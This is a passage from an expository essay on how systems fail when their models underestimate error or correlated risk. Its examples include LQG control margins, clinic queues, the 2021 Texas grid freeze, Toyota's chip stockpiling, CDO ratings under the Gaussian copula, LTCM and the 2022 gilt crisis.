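Two decades before the forest model, Doyle found a more extreme case of a design tuned to its model, in *feedback controllers*, devices such as autopilots that measure what a system is doing and correct it. The leading theory at the time, *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control, assumes that the system responds in proportion to its inputs and that disturbances are normally distributed. An LQG controller estimates the system's state from noisy measurements and uses the estimate to minimise the average of squared errors plus squared control effort.

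Early trials of LQG control were disappointing. *Editorial*, a short history of the field by Safonov and Fan (1997), describes an LQG controller for a Trident submarine that made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft concluded that engineers had to modify the "pure" theory with common sense.

The theory lacked a measure of how wrong the model could be before the controller failed. One such measure is the *gain margin*, which is how far the real system's response to a command can differ in strength from the modelled response before errors start to grow. In 1975 P. K. Wong, a student at MIT, proved that an optimal controller that can measure the system's whole state still works if the response is up to 50 per cent weaker than modelled, or stronger by any amount.

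Most real controllers have to estimate part of the state. The abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) states that the theory guarantees no stability margins for such controllers.

Doyle proved this with a small unstable system that has two state variables, only one of which the controller measures. Let m be the true strength of the response divided by the modelled strength, so that m = 1 means the model is right. The designer chooses q, the weight on errors relative to control effort, and the model includes disturbances of intensity σ. Doyle defined f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and showed that the system can be stable only if two conditions hold:

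- 1 + (1 − m)df > 0
- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

The first condition fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(df). If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and the controller fails when the response is 1 per cent stronger than modelled. By the second condition, it also fails when the response is 8 per cent weaker. If q and σ are both 9,600, it fails when the response is only 0.01 per cent stronger. Since d and f have no upper limit, the margin can be arbitrarily small. A larger q means that the designer cares more about accuracy, so in this example the margin shrinks partly because the designer demands better performance.

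The forest failed only when sparks fell in an unexpected pattern or a firebreak had a gap. An LQG controller can fail because of an ordinary measurement error in one number, since a controller that is optimal for one model may be useless for another that is almost identical. Doyle's proof is a counterexample, so it shows only that LQG controllers can be fragile. Many have ample margins, but the designer has to check each one.

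Doyle's suggested remedy was to design the estimator as if the system had more noise than it does. The resulting controller is less than optimal for the real noise but can be more tolerant of errors in the model. In his example, assuming very strong disturbances at the point where the control acts restores nearly all of the margin that Wong had proved for full measurement. By 1982 researchers had also developed ways to measure how well a system tolerates errors in several places at once.

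The larger change came in 1981, when George Zames introduced *H-infinity* control, which limits the greatest amplification of a disturbance at any frequency instead of minimising the average error. Doyle explains in *Robust and optimal control* (1996) that this measure let engineers treat disturbances and model errors together, with some loss of performance. The designer specifies a set of models around the best estimate and looks for a controller that works for all of them. By the mid-1990s, researchers could also calculate average performance under the worst model in the set.

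Such a guarantee covers only the errors that the designer included. Even very detailed models miss some of a system's behaviour, according to lecture slides from the University of Minnesota. Tolerance for error can also require a greater loss of performance than it did in the risk-averse forest. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that large networks whose parts respond in proportion to their inputs cannot maximise both their tolerance of changes in their connections and their efficiency at tasks such as transmitting information over long distances.

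## The cost of running close to capacity

The simplest way to make a system tolerate errors in its model is to add *slack*, which is capacity, stock, time or capital beyond what the expected case needs. Slack goes unused in the expected case, so a measure based only on that case includes the cost of slack but not its benefit.

Suppose a clinic costs $900 an hour to run and has one doctor, who needs six minutes per patient on average. The doctor's *utilisation* is the share of working time spent with patients. Raising it from 80 to 95 per cent cuts the cost per patient by 16 per cent, so a manager whose bonus depends on that cost will want to keep the doctor fully booked.

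### Why queues lengthen so fast

In the simplest model of a queue, patients arrive at random, one doctor sees them in order, and consultation times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The average time a patient spends in the clinic, including the consultation, is the average consultation time divided by (1 − utilisation).

| Utilisation | Cost per patient | Average time in the clinic | Time to recover if the doctor is away for an hour |
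|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $112.50 | 5 consultation times (30 minutes) | 4 hours |
| 90% | $100.00 | 10 consultation times (1 hour) | 9 hours |
| 95% | $94.74 | 20 consultation times (2 hours) | 19 hours |

Raising the doctor's workload from 90 to 95 per cent of capacity saves about $5 a patient and adds an hour to the average visit. It also slows recovery from interruptions. If the doctor is away for an hour at 95 per cent, 9.5 extra patients are left waiting, and the doctor has spare time to see only one of them every two hours.

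These figures assume a steady load. If utilisation alternates between 85 and 95 per cent, in periods long enough for the queue to settle, the average time in the clinic is 13.3 consultation times, compared with 10 at a steady 90 per cent. The busy periods add more waiting than the quiet ones remove, which is another example of Jensen's inequality.

Errors in the forecast also matter more near capacity. If 5 per cent more patients come than the manager expected, a clinic planned for 80 per cent runs at 84 per cent, and the average visit lengthens from 30 to 37.5 minutes. A clinic planned for 95 per cent runs at 99.75 per cent, and the average visit would eventually reach 40 hours. With 6 per cent more patients than expected, that clinic's queue would grow without end.

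Large systems can safely run closer to capacity than small ones. If ten doctors share one queue at 90 per cent utilisation, patients spend on average only 1.7 times as long in the clinic as in consultation, because a free doctor can take the next patient while a colleague is held up. Merging small queues therefore often improves efficiency. Merging them doesn't help against an epidemic, which raises the load on all ten doctors at once.

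### When a few jobs take very long

In the early 1930s, Felix Pollaczek and Aleksandr Khinchine worked out the average wait for any distribution of job lengths when customers arrive at random and one server takes them in order. Let S be the length of a job, E[S] its average, E[S²] the average of its square, ρ the utilisation and W the average wait before service.

1. An arriving customer finds the server busy with probability ρ. The job in progress then has E[S²]/(2E[S]) left to run on average. This is more than half an average job unless all jobs are equally long, because long jobs fill more of the day and customers are more likely to arrive during one.
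2. The number of customers already waiting averages the arrival rate times W. Serving them takes ρW on average, since ρ is the arrival rate times E[S].
3. Adding the two gives W = ρE[S²]/(2E[S]) + ρW, so W = ρE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)E[S]).

At 90 per cent utilisation, the average wait is 9 times the average job length if job lengths are exponentially distributed, but only 4.5 times if every job takes the same time. Standardising the work can therefore halve the wait without adding capacity.

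If job lengths have a power-law tail with an alpha of 2 or less, E[S²] is infinite, and so is the average wait, even at a light load. In practice job lengths have some limit, which makes the average wait finite, but the longest jobs still dominate it. Suppose a server is busy 50 per cent of the time, its jobs follow a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1.5 and a mean of six minutes, and it abandons any job after 8 hours. The average wait is about 21 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for exponential jobs with the same mean. Raising the limit to 80 hours increases the wait to about 65 minutes, although only one job in 3,700 would last longer than 8 hours.

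Stopping long jobs from blocking short ones is a better remedy for this kind of delay than adding capacity. If a computer divides its time equally among all waiting jobs, the average time a job spends in the system is again the average job time divided by (1 − ρ), however variable the jobs are.

### How large a buffer should be

The efficient amount of spare capacity depends on its cost and the cost of running short. Suppose each unit of spare capacity costs h per period, whether or not it is needed, and each unit of unmet demand costs p. An extra unit saves p whenever demand exceeds existing capacity, so adding capacity is worthwhile until the chance of running short falls to h/p.

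If a unit of capacity costs $1 and a unit of shortage costs $1,000, the planner should accept a shortage in 0.1 per cent of periods. Covering the other 99.9 per cent requires a buffer of 3.1 standard deviations above average demand if demand is normally distributed, and 5.9 if it follows a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. The table gives the average cost per period of each buffer, including shortages, with one unit equal to one standard deviation of demand.

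| Buffer | Cost if demand is normal | Cost if demand follows the Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 standard deviations | $3.4 | $13.6 |
| 5.9 standard deviations | $5.9 | $8.9 |

A planner who assumes normal demand when it actually follows a Student t distribution expects to pay $3.4 but pays four times as much. Assuming a Student t when demand is normal leads to a larger buffer than needed and wastes $2.5. The larger of the two buffers costs less on average if there is more than about a 35 per cent chance that demand follows the Student t.

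A fat tail does not always require more slack, and lean operation is right where a shortage is merely inconvenient. If a shortage costs only 20 times as much as the capacity to prevent it, the planner should cover 95 per cent of periods. That takes slack of 1.6 standard deviations under the normal distribution but only 1.4 under the Student t, whose values are closer to the average most of the time.

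### Texas before the freeze

Power grids need slack because supply must match demand from second to second. Planners usually measure this slack by the *reserve margin*, the percentage by which available generating capacity exceeds expected peak demand. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90 per cent of the state's load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) put ERCOT's reserve margin for the coming winter at 49.8 per cent, compared with a reference level of 13.75 per cent. ERCOT anticipated no reliability problems.

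ERCOT calculated the margin by comparing about 82,300 megawatts (MW) of resources with a forecast peak in demand of about 54,900 MW. The forecast assumed average winter weather and left out demand that customers had agreed to drop if asked. ERCOT also calculated harsher scenarios, and *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC (the federal energy regulator) and NERC, compares them with what happened.

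| | ERCOT's most extreme scenario | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate of demand without cuts) |
| Generation out of service | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW on average for over two days |
| Result | 1,352 MW to spare | 20,000 MW of demand cut off at the worst point |

The "extreme" peak was one that demand had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding, and ERCOT based it on the winter of 2011. The extreme outage level was the 95th percentile. If demand and outages were independent, both would reach these levels in one case in 200, but if the same cold causes both, this could happen in as many as one case in 20.

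ERCOT had a separate scenario for low wind but none that combined low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages. FERC and NERC calculate that such a scenario would have shown a deficit of 3,927 MW, which is still only a fifth of the eventual cuts.

### February 2021

An Arctic front reached Texas in the second week of February, and temperatures fell to 6 degrees Fahrenheit in Austin and 10 in Houston. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. Generating units were already failing, and the failures increased sharply towards midnight.

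When demand exceeds supply, the frequency of a grid's alternating current falls. If it stays too low, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. ERCOT ordered its first power cut, of 1,000 MW, at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, but more units failed and the frequency kept falling. At one point operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole grid. The frequency was below the critical level for more than four minutes before further cuts raised it again. The cuts lasted nearly three days.

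In Texas and the neighbouring grids hit by the cold, FERC and NERC attribute 44 per cent of the generating failures to freezing and 31 per cent to fuel problems, mostly a lack of natural gas. Another 21 per cent were mechanical or electrical, and these also became more common as temperatures fell. Gas wells froze, and production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana dropped to less than half of January's average just as households needed more gas for heating. Many gas-fired plants had no guaranteed supply because their contracts for gas or pipeline space allowed interruption. The power cuts also shut down some of the gas facilities supplying power plants.

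Suppose a grid has 100 plants of 800 MW each, and each is out of service 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Outages average 8,000 MW, close to the 8,616 MW that ERCOT considered typical, with a standard deviation of 2,400 MW. An outage of 34,000 MW would be almost 11 standard deviations above the average and would practically never happen if failures were independent, but one cold front can cause it. The spare plants in the 49.8 per cent margin were exposed to the same cold as the plants they were meant to back up, and many relied on the same gas supply.

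The neighbouring grids had slack that Texas lacked because they could import much more power. At one point MISO, which runs a grid from the Gulf coast to the Canadian border, imported nearly 13,000 MW from areas to the east with milder weather. ERCOT's links to other grids can carry little more than 1,000 MW. At their worst points, MISO and its neighbour SPP cut off 3,418 MW of demand between them.

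More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days. The state's final count, reported by Insurance Journal (2022), was 246 deaths. Of these people, 161 died of cold, 25 of existing illnesses that the crisis made worse, 22 on icy roads, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, 10 in fires and 9 from falls and other injuries. The true number may be much higher. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed estimate of four or five times the official count, which was 151 at the time. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion.

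Cold had endangered power supplies in the region in 2011, 2014 and 2018, and after 2011 FERC and NERC had recommended that plants prepare for winter, so the 2021 failure was not a black swan for the regulators. Yet 26 ERCOT units had no winter plan that year. Plans and ratings also gave limited protection. Across the whole affected region, 81 per cent of the freezing failures happened at temperatures that the unit's stated design should have withstood.

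Both the model and the objective were at fault. The scenarios understated how much demand and outages could rise together, and the reserve margin did not account for how severe a shortage would be. Alison Silverstein, who had worked for FERC and the Texas utility commission, said ERCOT's market had "historically been managed to minimize costs, not to assure excellent reliability", according to People Newspapers.

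### What Texas measures now

ERCOT's most extreme scenario for the following winter had a peak of 72,772 MW, still about 4,000 MW below the estimated demand of February 2021, according to S&P Global (2021).

The state utility commission adopted a new standard in August 2024, as a law passed after the freeze required, the American Public Power Association reports. Under the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region*, ERCOT simulates the grid many times and checks three limits:

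- Shortages that force power cuts must happen no more than once in ten years on average.
- A shortage must last less than 12 hours, except in up to 1 per cent of simulations.
- The cuts must stay below the amount that operators can safely rotate among customers, again except in up to 1 per cent of simulations.

The first limit alone would count the 2021 failure as one event, the same as a half-hour shortage. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that the other two are meant to address extreme events as well as frequent ones. They are an improvement, but they share a weakness with value at risk. A grid could pass even if 0.9 per cent of simulations contained a failure as bad as that of 2021, or ten times as bad. ERCOT must also report the average amount of energy customers would go without, which reflects the severity of the worst cases, but the standard sets no limit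 on it.

The results also depend on the weather in the simulations. For the first assessment under the standard, which covers 2026 and 2029, ERCOT improved its modelling of how long weather-related outages last, reweighted past weather years to allow for growing volatility, and assumed less benefit from winter protection (Warnken and Olson, 2026, *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*).

Short-term outlooks have improved. ERCOT (2025) estimated a 1.4 per cent chance of an emergency alert during the riskiest hour of January 2026's peak day, down from 8.5 per cent for the previous January. ERCOT had gained more than 11,000 MW of capacity in the meantime. Its inspectors found 5 serious breaches of the winter protection rules in the winter of 2024–25, compared with 75 two years earlier.

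For February 2026, ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2025) gives a reserve margin of 52.8 per cent at the riskiest hour, about the same as the figure that had reassured planners in 2020. Unlike the old assessment, it also gives probabilities. The chance of an alert at that hour was 1.13 per cent and the chance of power cuts 0.97 per cent, so about six in seven of the simulated emergencies led to cuts. In a severe storm with demand at 96,700 MW, the chance of cuts was 54 per cent, though ERCOT considered demand that high very unlikely. ERCOT counted only 5,980 MW from batteries with a rated capacity of 15,593 MW, since a battery that has run down overnight cannot supply power at 8 a.m.

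The Texas grid has since met a record winter demand of about 80,500 MW, in February 2025. In late January 2026 it came through a major winter storm, with a peak of 75,572 MW, without rotating power cuts. A joint review by FERC and NERC found better preparation and coordination across the country during that cold spell. Texas has now met demand about as high as the demand that overwhelmed its grid in 2021, but a longer or colder freeze could still do more damage.

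Growing demand is now using up the slack. ERCOT forecast in July 2026 that demand would double in six years (Cobler, 2026, *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*). The Institute for Energy Research, a group that campaigns on energy policy, notes that NERC lists ERCOT among five regions that could be at high risk of shortages by 2030. A meteorologist quoted in *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter* (Trapnell, 2026) said that ERCOT's December briefing put the risk of an alert higher this winter than last, because demand was growing faster.

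### Just-in-time supply

The Texas freeze also closed computer chip factories in Austin, which worsened a worldwide shortage that was already stopping car plants. Toyota, the company best known for keeping little inventory, at first coped better than most of its rivals.

In Toyota's *just-in-time* system, parts reach the assembly line shortly before workers need them. This saves money on storage and on the capital tied up in stock. It also exposes problems sooner, because a faulty batch stops the line within hours instead of lying in a warehouse for weeks. In a 1999 study of 52 Japanese car and parts makers, Marvin Lieberman and Lieven Demeester found that a 10 per cent cut in stocks raised labour productivity by about 1 per cent, typically a year later. The reserve that a buffer calculation recommends therefore costs more than its storage, because it can also lower productivity.

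A firm can also recover quickly without much stock if its suppliers can adapt. In 1997 a fire destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake-pressure valves, and Toyota held only a few days' supply. Other suppliers improvised production lines, and the assembly plants reopened after two days. This worked because the valve was simple enough for other machine shops to make. It would not work for computer chips, because suppliers cannot quickly set up a chip factory.

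The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 exposed this limit. They closed a plant of the chip maker Renesas for about three months, and Toyota needed about six months to restore normal production abroad. Toyota then mapped its suppliers' suppliers and listed about 500 parts that needed a more secure supply. According to a Reuters report of March 2021, Toyota asked suppliers to hold between two and six months' stock of chips, depending on how long a new order took to arrive. In return, it let them keep part of the money they would normally have given up in yearly price cuts.

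When the chip shortage hit in early 2021, Volkswagen, Ford and General Motors cut production, while Toyota said it had up to four months of chips in stock. Toyota's buffer covered several months, but the shortage lasted more than a year. In August Toyota announced that it would build 40 per cent fewer cars in September than planned, partly because COVID-19 had closed parts factories in South-East Asia.

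A rough calculation shows why Toyota stockpiled chips but not every part. Suppose the chips in a car cost $500 and holding stock costs 20 per cent of its value a year. A four-month supply then adds about $33 to the cost of each car. If every lost sale costs $3,000 in profit, the stock pays for itself if it prevents about six weeks of stoppage every ten years. Holding four months of all parts, at $15,000 a car, would add $1,000 to the cost of each car and would pay for itself only if it prevented the loss of a third of all production.

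Studies of larger groups of companies also support holding moderate inventories. Hong Chen, Murray Frank and Owen Wu (2005) examined American manufacturers between 1981 and 2000. Firms with unusually high inventories had poor long-term share returns, and firms with slightly below-average inventories had good ones, but those with the lowest inventories had only ordinary returns. Kevin Hendricks, Vinod Singhal and Rongrong Zhang (2009) found that, after 307 announcements of supply disruptions, share prices fell less at firms with more slack. Neither study can prove that inventories caused the difference, since well-run firms may both choose sensible inventory levels and earn good returns. Twenty years of share prices may also include few disruptions as severe as those of 2011 or 2021, in which case they understate the value of a reserve.

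## Risks that were assumed to be separate and failed together

The spare power plants in Texas were of little use in the 2021 freeze because the cold shut them down along with the plants they backed up. Banks and investors face the same danger when they spread money over many loans or markets. Spreading money lowers risk if losses are largely independent, because when one loan or market does badly, the others usually perform normally. If a single cause can produce most of the losses at once, adding more loans or markets gives little extra protection.

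### A pool of 100 loans

Suppose a bank holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. If the defaults are independent, the bank can expect about five, and the chance of 15 or more is about 1 in 7,400.

Now suppose that each loan has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting in nine years out of ten and a 32 per cent chance in the tenth, when the economy slumps. The average is still 5 per cent (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32). But a slump almost always brings 15 or more defaults and an ordinary year almost never does, so the chance of 15 or more is now about 1 in 10.

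A larger pool helps the bank much only if defaults are independent. Going from 100 loans to 10,000 then cuts the standard deviation of the default rate from 2.2 percentage points to 0.2. If slumps drive defaults, the standard deviation falls only from 9.2 points to 9.0.

The bank may not be able to tell from its records which case it faces. Ten years of data have a 35 per cent chance of containing no slump. The loans would then appear to default independently, 2 per cent of the time, because in ordinary years they do. An analyst using that record would put the chance of 15 or more defaults at about 1 in 600 million.

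### How slicing made top-rated securities

In the years before 2008, banks turned risky American mortgages into securities with the highest credit rating, AAA. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the method with two bonds, each of which has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools the bonds and sells two claims on the pool, called *tranches*. The junior tranche takes the first dollar of losses, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior tranche fails only if both default. If the bonds default independently, the junior tranche has a 19 per cent chance of failing and the senior tranche a 1 per cent chance. If the bonds always default together, the senior tranche has a 10 per cent chance of failing and is no safer than the bonds.

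The bank can then repeat the process. It pools two junior slices from separate pairs of bonds and sells a new senior slice that fails only if both of them fail. If the bonds default independently, the chance of that is 3.6 per cent, so the new slice is safer than the original bonds even though it is made from two very risky slices.

Rating agencies grade debt from AAA down through AA, A, BBB (the lowest *investment grade*), BB, B, CCC and CC to C. Fitch put the default rate of AAA corporate bonds at 0.02 per cent a year. A slice of the 100-loan pool that loses money only if 15 or more loans default would be at least that safe if the defaults were independent. If slumps caused the defaults, the slice would have a 10 per cent chance of losing money each year, which would place it between CCC and CC.

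Coval and colleagues report that by mid-2007 the United States alone had 37,000 AAA-rated issues of this kind. About 60 per cent of such products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bonds.

### What the Gaussian copula assumed

To rate a slice, an agency needs to know how likely it is that many borrowers will default together. The usual tool was the *Gaussian copula*, a family of models for estimating the distribution of losses on a pool of loans or bonds. *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the history of these models through 114 interviews. A simple version works as follows.

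1. Give each borrower a score equal to √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z. Here M is a factor that all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Z is the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.
2. Count a borrower as defaulting if the score falls below a cut-off. For a 5 per cent chance of default, the cut-off is −1.645.
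3. Draw M once and Z separately for every borrower, count the defaults, and repeat many times to get the distribution of losses.

The normal distribution limits how strongly extreme events can cluster. If ρ is 0.3 and two borrowers each have a 5 per cent chance of default, the default of one raises the other's chance to 14 per cent. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance, the default of one raises the other's chance to only 1.5 per cent. For any ρ below 1, this conditional chance approaches zero as defaults become rarer. The model therefore makes the rarest defaults almost independent, although they matter most to the holder of an AAA slice.

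The agencies also had to choose the correlation, ρ. In November 2001 Standard & Poor's adopted 0.3 for securities from the same sector, such as those backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit). It used the same figure for companies in the same industry. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* that such estimates rested largely on judgement. Records of subprime securities went back only to the 1990s, a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession.

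The agencies' organisation made the problem harder to see. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how one group evaluated mortgage securities while another evaluated the securities built from them. The second group treated mortgage securities much as it treated corporate debt.

### How small errors grew

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, and lost half its value if it did. In each pool, a junior slice absorbed losses up to 6 per cent of the pool's total value, a middle slice absorbed losses from 6 to 12 per cent, and a senior slice absorbed the rest. They then pooled the 40 middle slices and divided that pool in the same proportions. Traders call the result a *CDO-squared*, because the original slices are collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs.

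The bonds were below investment grade, but the senior slices, 88 per cent of each pool, qualified for AAA. The middle slices only just reached investment grade. When Coval and colleagues pooled and sliced them again, 94 per cent of the new security qualified for AAA. The table gives the ratings, without plus or minus signs, that the slices would deserve if the bonds were riskier than assumed.

| Chance that a bond defaults within five years | Senior slice of a bond pool | Middle slice of a bond pool | Middle slice of the CDO-squared |
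|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (the assumption) | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| 10% | A | CCC | Below the scale |
| 12.5% | BBB | CC | Below the scale |

A middle slice starts to lose money at the 13th default in its pool and has lost everything by the 24th. A rise in defaults that barely affects the senior slice can wipe out the middle one, and the CDO-squared contains only middle slices. If the chance of default is 10 per cent instead of 5, the senior slice of a bond pool loses 0.01 per cent of its expected payoff, while the middle slice of the CDO-squared loses half.

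The simulation treated bonds in different pools as independent. This assumption understated the risk, because real mortgage pools all depended on American house prices. If all 40 pools had always suffered the same losses, the "AAA" middle slice of the CDO-squared would have had about a 2 per cent chance of failing over five years, the same as each of the slices inside it.

The published results may also understate how fragile the first round of slicing was. Coval and colleagues give the correlation, ρ, as 0.20, but the standard model reproduces their default rates only if ρ is 0.04 (√ρ = 0.2). With ρ at 0.20, direct calculation gives the senior slice of a bond pool about a 1.3 per cent chance of losses within five years. That is roughly 13 times the AAA rate, so the slice would not have earned a AAA rating.

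### Predicted and actual losses

In its rating model, Fitch assumed that 0.19 per cent of AAA bonds default within ten years. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14 per cent of the AAA slices it had rated in CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt. Of 30 AAA slices that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell to junk (below investment grade). These figures cannot be compared directly with the 0.19 per cent, because a downgrade is a revised opinion, not a default.

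Estimates of money lost allow a better comparison. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) studied 727 CDOs of this type with an original value of $641 billion and put their eventual losses at $420 billion, or about 66 per cent. *Lemons and CDOs* (2012) also reports the $420 billion figure. If AAA slices made up 60 per cent of the value, as they did across structured products generally, the lower-rated slices could have absorbed at most 40 of those 66 percentage points. The AAA slices must then have lost at least 42 per cent of their value, over 200 times the share that Fitch expected to default at all.

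All these securities were exposed to the same fall in house prices, so they are closer to one observation than to 727 independent ones. We cannot use them to estimate how often such a slump occurs, but the securities did fail together in this one.

### Why practitioners kept a model they distrusted

Many of the people who used the Gaussian copula knew its faults. Before the crisis, MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight *quants*, the mathematicians who build banks' models. Five gave an opinion of the copula, and four of those were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. Even the most favourable conceded that it lacked fat tails. The quants also complained that the model allows only one correlation for a pool, yet they had to assume a different one for each slice to match market prices. The sample is small, but the timing of the interviews rules out hindsight as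 an explanation for the criticism.

MacKenzie and Spears found that bonuses were a strong reason to keep the model, which one quant called "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). A deal might run for ten years, but traders wanted the bank to record the whole expected profit on the first day, so that it counted towards that year's bonus. Auditors and risk managers would allow this if the deal could be valued, and the trader's hedge confirmed, with the model everyone used.

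While other banks set prices with the copula, a better model's hedges would have looked wrong and might have lost money for years. The copula also gave traders at different banks a common language, since they could agree a deal by agreeing a correlation. Quants at J.P. Morgan developed the standard version, but the bank adopted it only a year later, because everyone else had.

These interviews concern traders in corporate debt, whose losses were large but did not threaten their banks' survival. The ruinous losses came from CDOs backed by mortgage securities, including $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at AIG and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch. Buyers of these CDOs had mostly left the analysis to the rating agencies. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, and got a blank stare because the firm had no model of its own.

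### How users of a model create dependence

The corporate-debt traders had their own crisis in May 2005. Several hedge funds had sold insurance on the junior slices of corporate CDOs and bought it on the middle slices. This protected them if companies in general became riskier, but not if only one or two did. On 5 May Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk. The funds lost money together because they held the same position. MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees believed that one large fund closed its position after the downgrades, which moved prices against the others and pushed some of them to do the same.

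*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) compares such episodes to the opening of London's Millennium Bridge in June 2000. Each walker pushes slightly sideways with every step, and the engineers could reasonably expect the pushes of a thousand people to cancel out. But when the bridge moved, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which made it move more. In later tests, the wobble grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply with ten more.

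Firms that hold similar assets under similar risk limits can be forced to sell at the same time. These limits are usually based on value at risk, which rises when prices become more volatile. When prices fall and volatility rises, many firms exceed their limits at once, and their sales push prices down further. Danielsson and Shin say that risk managers treat the market like roulette, where the bets don't affect the outcome, although in a crisis it is more like poker, where each player's result depends on what the others do. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, describes the same cycle in the crisis of 2007 to 2009.

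The cycle depends on *leverage*, the ratio of a firm's assets to its own capital. A firm with $100 of assets and $4 of capital has leverage of 25. If prices fall by 1 per cent, it has $99 of assets and $3 of capital, so its leverage rises to 33, and it must sell $24 of assets to get back to 25. For small price falls, a firm with leverage L must sell about L − 1 per cent of its assets for each 1 per cent fall. Suppose that when all such firms sell 1 per cent of their assets, the price falls by a further k per cent. Each round of sales then causes a price fall (L − 1)k times as large as the one before. The total fall is the original fall divided by 1 − (L − 1)k.

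If k is 0.04, the final fall is 1.2 times the original shock when firms have leverage of 5, and 25 times when they have leverage of 25. With leverage of 26, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the firms fail. If only a tenth of the holders follow the rule, k drops to 0.004, and the final fall at a leverage of 25 is only 1.1 times the original shock. The value of k is invented, and no firm can calculate it from its own accounts, because it depends on how many others hold the same assets and would have to sell them.

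### Long-Term Capital Management in 1998

The best-documented case is Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), the hedge fund whose partners called its collapse a "10 sigma" event. It looked for pairs of similar assets with different prices, bought the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The price difference in each trade was small, so the fund borrowed heavily to multiply the profit.

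*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) is the official account of the fund. Long-Term Capital Management returned about 40 per cent a year in 1995 and 1996 and slightly less than 20 per cent in 1997. It then returned $2.7 billion to investors, cutting its capital to $4.8 billion, but apparently kept its positions as large as before. Its assets were more than $125 billion, over 25 times its capital.

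The managers believed that the fund's positions were well diversified and together no riskier than American shares bought without borrowed money. The fund had over 60,000 trades in North America, Europe and Asia. But most of them were versions of one bet, that the extra return investors demanded for holding risky or hard-to-sell assets would shrink. On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere rushed to safe assets, and this extra return rose in many markets at the same time.

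LTCM lost $1.8 billion in August. This was about 1.4 per cent of its assets, but 44 per cent of its capital at the start of the month. The fund could not sell quickly without moving prices against itself, and its lenders demanded more collateral. On 23 September, 14 banks and securities firms agreed to put in $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. LTCM had estimated that its default would cost its 17 largest trading partners a total of $3 billion to $5 billion.

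Danielsson and Shin argue that imitators made LTCM's losses worse. Other hedge funds and the trading desks of large banks had copied LTCM's trades, so when some sold, the rest lost money. Danielsson and Shin call a collapse under these conditions "a near certainty". The sequence of events fits their account, but they do not measure how much of the price movement came from forced sales and how much from Russia's default, which would have hurt LTCM even without imitators.

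### British pension funds in 2022

Researchers could make that measurement for a later crisis in the market for *gilts* (British government bonds). Many company pension schemes use *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy long-term gilts. When interest rates fall, the gilts gain value, which helps offset the higher cost of future pensions. When rates rise, the gilts lose value and the fund needs more capital, even though the scheme as a whole may be better off.

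On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts, and gilt prices dropped. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described what followed in a letter to Parliament. On 26 September, LDI managers warned that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day. By the evening of 27 September, several funds were close to owing more than their assets were worth. The Bank expected that their lenders would then sell the gilts they held as collateral and drive prices down further. The next morning it offered to buy gilts, and the interest rate on 30-year gilts fell by more than a percentage point that day. Over the first six days it bought only £3.7 billion.

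The 30-year rate had risen by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. Tests of the funds had assumed a rise of at most 1 point, which seemed severe because the largest one-day rise since 2000 had been 0.29 points. But those records came from a market in which LDI funds had not been forced to sell on this scale.

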